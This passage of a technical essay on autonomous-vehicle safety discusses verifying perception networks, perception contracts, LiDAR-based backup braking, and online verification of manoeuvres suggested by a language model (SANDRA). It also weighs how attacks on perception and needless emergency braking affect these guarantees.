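The vehicle benchmark comes closest to the safe-distance rules. A generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier must prove that when all five inputs vary slightly, the estimate stays within a slightly wider range around the requested distance. This property requires the estimate to be accurate as well as stable, but α,β-CROWN could prove it in only 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. The two networks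 were also trained together, so they may have matching errors. If the generator draws every vehicle a little too small and the second network has been trained to correct for this, the proof will succeed even though the estimates would be wrong on real images.

### A stable answer can be wrong

Local robustness requires the network's output to stay the same when an image changes by at most ε, so a network that outputs "empty road" for every image satisfies it. Researchers avoid this problem by checking images whose correct labels they know. On the road, images have no labels, and almost every image is new. A camera that takes 25 images per second produces 90,000 in an hour, and a proof about a test image covers only images that differ from it by at most ε.

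A car could instead check each new image as it arrives. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that uses local checks of the network while the system runs to filter out inputs on which the network may behave incorrectly. The check has to be fast because a new image arrives every 0.04 seconds, but the quickest proofs for the 138-million-parameter classifier took about nine seconds. Even an instant proof would show only that similar images get the same answer, and that answer may be wrong.

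Too much robustness can be dangerous. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes crosses an unlit road, and no pixel differs by more than 5 brightness levels from the same scene without the pedestrian. If the network correctly reports an empty road for the empty scene, and is robust to changes of up to 5 levels from that scene, it will also report an empty road with the pedestrian in it. Whoever chooses ε therefore assumes that no change up to that size matters, and someone has to check that assumption.

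Ideally, a proof would show that the network reports a pedestrian exactly when the image contains one. That would require a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like in an image, and nobody has one, just as nobody has one for cars. If engineers could write such a definition, they would hardly need to train a network on examples. Mitra and colleagues make the same point about lane markings, which can't realistically be specified in terms of pixels.

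They suggest specifying the result instead. For a lane detector, engineers can state how far its estimate of the car's distance from the lane centre may differ from the true distance. A network verifier can't prove that the estimate stays within this limit, because the true distance isn't one of the network's inputs. But engineers can measure the error on labelled recordings and then work out how much error the rest of the vehicle can tolerate.

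## Keeping the vehicle safe when perception is wrong

The worked example for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) shows how a vehicle can allow for perception errors. Both cars travel at 20 metres per second, and the rear car needs a gap of 40.4 metres if its measurements are exact. Suppose its perception module can be wrong about the front car's speed by up to 1 metre per second and its distance by up to 2 metres. If the measured speed is 20, the front car may be travelling at only 19. It would then stop in 22.6 metres instead of 25, which raises the required gap to 42.8 metres. The measured gap may also be 2 metres too long, so the rear car should treat the gap as safe only if the measurement is at least 44.8 metres.

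The two error limits form a perception contract, a stated bound on perception error that comes with a proof that the rest of the vehicle is safe for every error within it. The proof relies on the RSS theorem, which covers every true gap above the required one, and the extra 4.4 metres ensure that the true gap is large enough. Looser limits require a larger reported gap. If the speed error could reach 5 metres per second, the reported gap would have to be 53 metres. If the distance error could reach 8 metres, roughly the average that Chen and colleagues measured for the strongest attack at this range, the reported gap would have to be 51 metres.

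An attack that deletes the front car from the object list breaks the contract. Perception then reports an empty road when there is a car 45 metres ahead, and no limit in metres covers that error. The proof remains correct, but it no longer applies to the autonomous vehicle.

### From the controller back to perception

Mitra and colleagues divide the work on a contract into two steps. Engineers first prove that the vehicle is safe whenever its perception estimates stay within the contract (correctness). They then measure how often the estimates do so by comparing them with the true values, in simulations or on specially instrumented drives (conformance).

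The RSS example started from the error limits, whereas *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) starts from the errors that a controller can tolerate. One of its two case studies is a simulated electric vehicle that keeps to its lane. A neural network finds the lane markings in each camera image, and further processing uses them to estimate the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. The controller steers back towards the centre, more sharply the further away the car seems to be.

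How much perception error is tolerable depends on where the car is in its lane. Suppose the car must never move further from the centre of the lane than it already is. If it is 80 centimetres to the left and the network reports 50, the car still steers right, as it should. If it is 10 centimetres to the left, the same 30-centimetre error places it 20 centimetres to the right, and the car steers further left. A single error limit for the whole lane would be too strict near the edge or too lax near the centre.

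Hsieh and colleagues therefore let the limit vary. They ran the network on images from known positions and fitted linear formulas that predict its typical estimate from the true values. They then analyzed the controller's code to calculate the largest set of estimates around each typical estimate that would still keep the car safe. Finally, they used a program checker to confirm that the car stays safe as long as every estimate comes from these sets.

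The match between the sets and the real network varied across roads with different lighting and numbers of lanes. It was above 90% in some conditions, and Hsieh and colleagues attribute the poorer matches elsewhere to the strict requirement they imposed on every step of the proof. At 25 images per second, even a 90% match would leave two or three estimates outside the contract every second, and the proof covers only drives that have none. One bad estimate usually does little harm, because a car at 20 metres per second travels less than a metre before the next image, but an attacker can make the error last.

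*Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Hsieh, 2023) treats the camera and the network as one component, which avoids having to specify the right answer for every possible image. Even at 224 × 224 pixels, there are about 10 to the power of 362,000 possible images. The thesis also applies the method to a robot that follows rows of corn and to a formation of drones, and tests all three systems in simulation. These tests sample conditions that the researchers chose, so, like the conformal bounds discussed earlier, they give no assurance against someone who searches for the worst condition.

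Contracts can also show when a vehicle should not operate. Mitra and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with a wide range of conditions and narrows it until the contract passes both steps. Researchers used it to find safe ranges of ambient light and sun angle for aircraft that land by camera. For a car, the result might be a ban on driving into a low sun.

A moving car doesn't know the true gap, so it can't check directly whether its perception meets the contract, but it can work backwards from the current report to the true situations that could have produced it. If perception reports a gap of 44.8 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, the true gap is between 42.8 and 46.8 metres and the true speed is between 19 and 21 metres per second. The widened RSS gap is safe for the worst combination of these values. According to Mitra and colleagues, researchers have used the same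 inversion to correct an aircraft's course during automated landing.

Other methods in their survey replace the fixed limits with probabilities. Engineers measure how often a detector makes each kind of mistake on test images, then give these rates to a probabilistic model checker along with a model of the vehicle. One case study concerns a car that meets a pedestrian in a city. If such a car has three independent chances to notice the pedestrian and a 10% probability of missing each time, it misses all three in one approach out of a thousand. This figure does not apply under attack, because a printed pattern that hides the pedestrian in the first image will probably also hide them in the third.

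### A second detector that can brake

Contracts deal with uncertainty about objects that perception has reported. If perception misses an object entirely, the car has no value to adjust and needs another way to detect it.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adds a second detector that is simple enough to analyse. The design follows the Simplex architecture from control engineering, in which a simple, verified controller takes over from a complicated one when there is danger. The ordinary software, which uses neural networks, drives the car. A separate safety layer searches the LiDAR data for obstacles and applies the brakes if it finds one that the networks have missed and the car might hit before it can stop.

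The safety layer uses a geometric algorithm called Depth Clustering, which compares neighbouring laser points from the bottom of the scan upwards. On a flat road, the line from one point to the next is horizontal. Where a beam hits the back of a car, the line turns sharply upwards, and if its angle changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm counts the point as part of an obstacle. A car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is, so the algorithm doesn't classify obstacles, and changing labels like those in the Tempe crash would not affect it.

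*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that engineers can calculate in advance what such an algorithm will detect. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle x metres away if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where the constants k and b depend on the height of the scanner and the angles of its beams.

The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public recordings, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison confirmed 7,402 detections and left 163 doubtful cases. The researchers inspected these by hand and concluded that the detector had missed nothing. They attributed 153 cases to inaccurate labels, and in the other ten the detector had split one vehicle into several boxes. The result is impressive, although it depends partly on the researchers' judgement,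 and many of the 7,565 labelled obstacles must be the same vehicles in successive frames.

#### Which errors it covers, and at what speed

The guarantee applies when the networks fail to report an obstacle that is stationary or moving away. If a child runs into the road, the safety layer would still brake, but there is no proof that the car would stop in time. A large distance error also counts as a failure to report. With the tolerance in the Waymo test, 10 centimetres plus 5% of the distance, a car 20 metres away that is reported at 28 metres would count as missed.

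The safety layer does nothing about misread signs. It would not have kept the Waymo cars out of closed freeway lanes either, because an empty lane contains no obstacle. Once the networks detect an obstacle, the safety layer leaves the decision to the planner, even if the planner then drives the car into it. Bansal and colleagues justify this by noting that hitting a deer may be better than colliding with another vehicle.

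The car must also drive slowly enough to stop within the range of certain detection. The highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the car's braking, L the computing delay and D the distance available for stopping. In the simulated set-up, with braking of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit is 17.7 metres per second (64 km/h). This corresponds to a stopping distance of 21 metres. The simulated scanner has a range of 100 metres, but its beams spread out with distance, and beyond about 21 metres the algorithm might miss something as low as the rear of a saloon car (75 centimetres).

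The two cars in the RSS example, at 72 km/h, are too fast for this guarantee. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the limit falls to 13 metres per second (47 km/h). A scanner with more beams would raise the limit. The assumed delay is too short, since the detector alone took up to 0.038 seconds in the researchers' own measurements, but correcting it lowers the original limit only to about 17.4 metres per second (63 km/h).

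In simulation, the researchers placed a stationary vehicle in the car's path and removed it from the networks' object list. They compared the car with one that braked immediately. Below the speed limit, the outcomes were identical, so the safety layer avoided every collision that immediate braking could avoid. Above the limit, the car with the safety layer had more collisions than the one that braked immediately.

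#### Deceiving the laser scanner

The guarantee assumes that every laser beam returns from the first solid object it hits. Fog breaks this assumption. The researchers' rule of thumb is that haze cuts a scanner's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A range of 10 metres would lower the speed limit to about 44 km/h. A range of 1 metre would disable the detector, because the algorithm needs a point on the road in front of the obstacle and the simulated scanner's lowest beam reaches the road 3.9 metres away.

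Bansal and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who interfere with the laser signal, and objects with extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. The second detector should still help against many of the attacks described earlier. A printed pattern that hides a car from a camera network doesn't change the car's shape, so laser beams still reflect off it. But an attacker who also removes the laser returns hides the car from both layers, so the vehicle doesn't brake.

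### Checking each plan before driving it

Online verification checks every plan before the car carries it out, whereas emergency braking acts only once an obstacle is already in the way. Althoff and Dolan described online verification for road vehicles in 2014, and Pek, Manzinger and colleagues used it in 2020 to prevent automated vehicles from causing accidents. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies it to a car whose manoeuvres come from a large language model.

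For each decision, the verifier calculates every place that other road users could occupy over the next second or two if they keep to the assumed traffic rules and physical limits. It then calculates which positions and speeds the car could reach without entering any of those places. If at any point no such position and speed remains, the verifier rejects the manoeuvre. The car also needs a fallback manoeuvre that brings it to a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill. It adopts a new plan only if it will still have a verified fallback afterwards. Otherwise it carries out its existing fallback, so if it starts with a fallback, it always has one.

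Suppose a car is about to pass a stopped van on a road with a limit of 50 km/h. Passing takes five seconds, during which an oncoming driver could legally travel 70 metres. If the car travels 40 metres in that time, the opposite lane must be clear for about 110 metres. At first, the car's fallback is to brake and drop back behind the van. Once it is level with the van, it needs a different fallback, probably to finish passing. The verifier must approve the new fallback before the car gives up the old one.

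If a bend hides part of the 110 metres, a cautious verifier can assume that a car is about to come round it, because the vehicle can identify which part of the road is hidden from its sensors. If an attacker has deleted a car, perception reports that part of the road as visible and empty, so the verifier approves the plan. Online verification therefore covers uncertainty about what known road users will do, but it needs something like the second detector to cover those missing from the list.

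In SANDRA, the language model suggests three manoeuvres in order of preference, and the car takes the first one that passes verification. In one test, a simulated car approached traffic lights after the user had told it to drive faster. The verifier rejected GPT-4o's first two suggestions, which both involved moving to the right-hand lane, because they would have led to a collision. The third, to slow down and stay in lane, was safe. With German traffic rules added to the check, the third suggestion also failed, because the car was going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly. That left only the fallback, and the car stopped.

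Lin and colleagues also compared SANDRA with DiLu, a language-model driver without formal verification, on a simulated highway. The table gives the results for dense traffic on four lanes. Each method had 30 six-second runs, and the distances are averages over the runs without a collision.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Distance (m) | Time in fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 94.8 | – |
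| SANDRA, checked against the most likely movements of others | 73.3% | 93.7 | 6.8% |
| SANDRA, checked against all assumed movements | 100% | 88.6 | 7.4% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 70.1 | 26.9% |

Checking against all assumed movements prevented every collision and shortened the distance only slightly, both here and in two other traffic settings. The simulator supplied the positions of the other vehicles, so these results don't show how well the method works when perception is wrong. GPT-4o's speed is another obstacle to using it in a real car. It took 5.6 seconds on average to answer, while the check against all movements covered only the next 1.6 seconds, so the car would have fallen back on emergency manoeuvres while it waited. The verification took only 0.03 seconds.

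#### Plans that fail later

A manoeuvre can avoid every collision and still take the car somewhere it shouldn't go. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) therefore check commands against the whole journey. Their monitor predicts a few steps ahead and rejects commands that would bring the car too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. It also rejects commands that would make the car enter a restricted area, skip a required checkpoint or run out of fuel.

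When faulty commands were injected into 108 simulated journeys, 44% of the journeys succeeded without a monitor and 73% succeeded with one. The monitor also reduced violations of restricted areas from 31% to 15%. Monitors that checked only for immediate driving hazards detected none of the faults in the journey.

In all 30 failed journeys that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the monitor had triggered the fallback, which was to slow down and keep to the lane, but this didn't prevent the failure. Twenty-four of the failures involved a breach of driving safety. Unlike SANDRA, their monitor doesn't verify the fallback before relying on it. The faults in the experiment were in the commands, so it didn't test false perception. The monitor gets the restricted areas from the description of the journey, so it wouldn't stop a car from entering a construction zone that the car had failed to recognise.

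### What caution costs

Caution can violate an obligation, because SANDRA's rules include the German ban on needless hard braking. In the dense traffic above, without traffic rules in the check, the car that guarded against all movements complied with this ban in only 14.3 of 30 time steps. With the rules in the check, the figure rose to 23.9, but the formula counts every fallback as justified braking, and this car used its fallback more often. Lin and colleagues explain that most runs began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so it had to brake at once. On a longer journey, the car would presumably comply for a larger share of the time.

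The monitor for whole journeys makes similar mistakes. With the four-step horizon that Tsai and Hariri recommend, it rejected 8% of acceptable commands when nothing was wrong.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Synergistic Simplex* that Perception Simplex also brakes more than necessary, and can slow a car substantially even when the networks make no mistakes. Their new design gives the safety layer the lane markings that a neural network has detected. If the networks have missed an obstacle in the car's own lane, the safety layer brakes as before. If the obstacle is in a neighbouring lane, it only releases the accelerator, and it ignores obstacles beyond that lane. Where the planner allows it, the safety layer can also send the planner the obstacle's position and request a new plan, and it brakes only if that plan is unsafe too.

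The safety layer now depends on an unverified network, which safety standards normally prohibit. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds as long as lane detection works. When lane and obstacle detection both fail, the new design is riskier than the old one. Suppose a lane error alone causes a dangerous command 10% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 50% of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer 50% of the time. Their formulas then give a 10% risk for the old design, 32.5% for the new one and 55% for a car without a safety layer.

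They argue that this case lies outside both guarantees and that the new design adds no new ways to fail. The second claim seems wrong, because if a lane error places a stopped car in the neighbouring lane, the new design only releases the accelerator where the old one would have braked. The two errors may also have a common cause. In their main test system, one network produces both the lanes and the obstacles from the same sensor data, so an attacker might corrupt both at once.

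The danger of a needless emergency stop depends largely on what is behind the car. Suppose the car brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared from 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and a driver 10 metres behind at the same speed reacts after one second and brakes equally hard. The driver hits the car at a relative speed of 7.5 metres per second (27 km/h). If the safety layer made a thousand needless stops for every necessary one, and one needless stop in a thousand ended like this, it would cause as many collisions as it prevented. The collisions it caused would probably be milder, since both vehicles in a rear-end collision are moving the same way and their occupants have some protection, unlike a pedestrian.

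An attacker can choose when the stop happens, even if the safeguards work as designed. A laser that plants a false obstacle in the LiDAR data could make Perception Simplex brake in front of a truck, even though the car's networks correctly classify the road as clear. In a car with SANDRA, a false vehicle just ahead could leave no acceptable manoeuvre except the fallback.

This weakness is hard to remove without bringing back the original one. If either of two detectors can stop the car, an attacker can force a stop by planting a false obstacle in only one of them. Requiring both to agree prevents this, but then an attacker can keep the car from braking by hiding a real obstacle from only one. Perception Simplex lets the safety layer brake alone, which seems right in a city, where a needless stop is usually less harmful than hitting a pedestrian. The choice is harder on a motorway, where a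 sudden stop is dangerous and the car is going too fast for the braking guarantee to hold.
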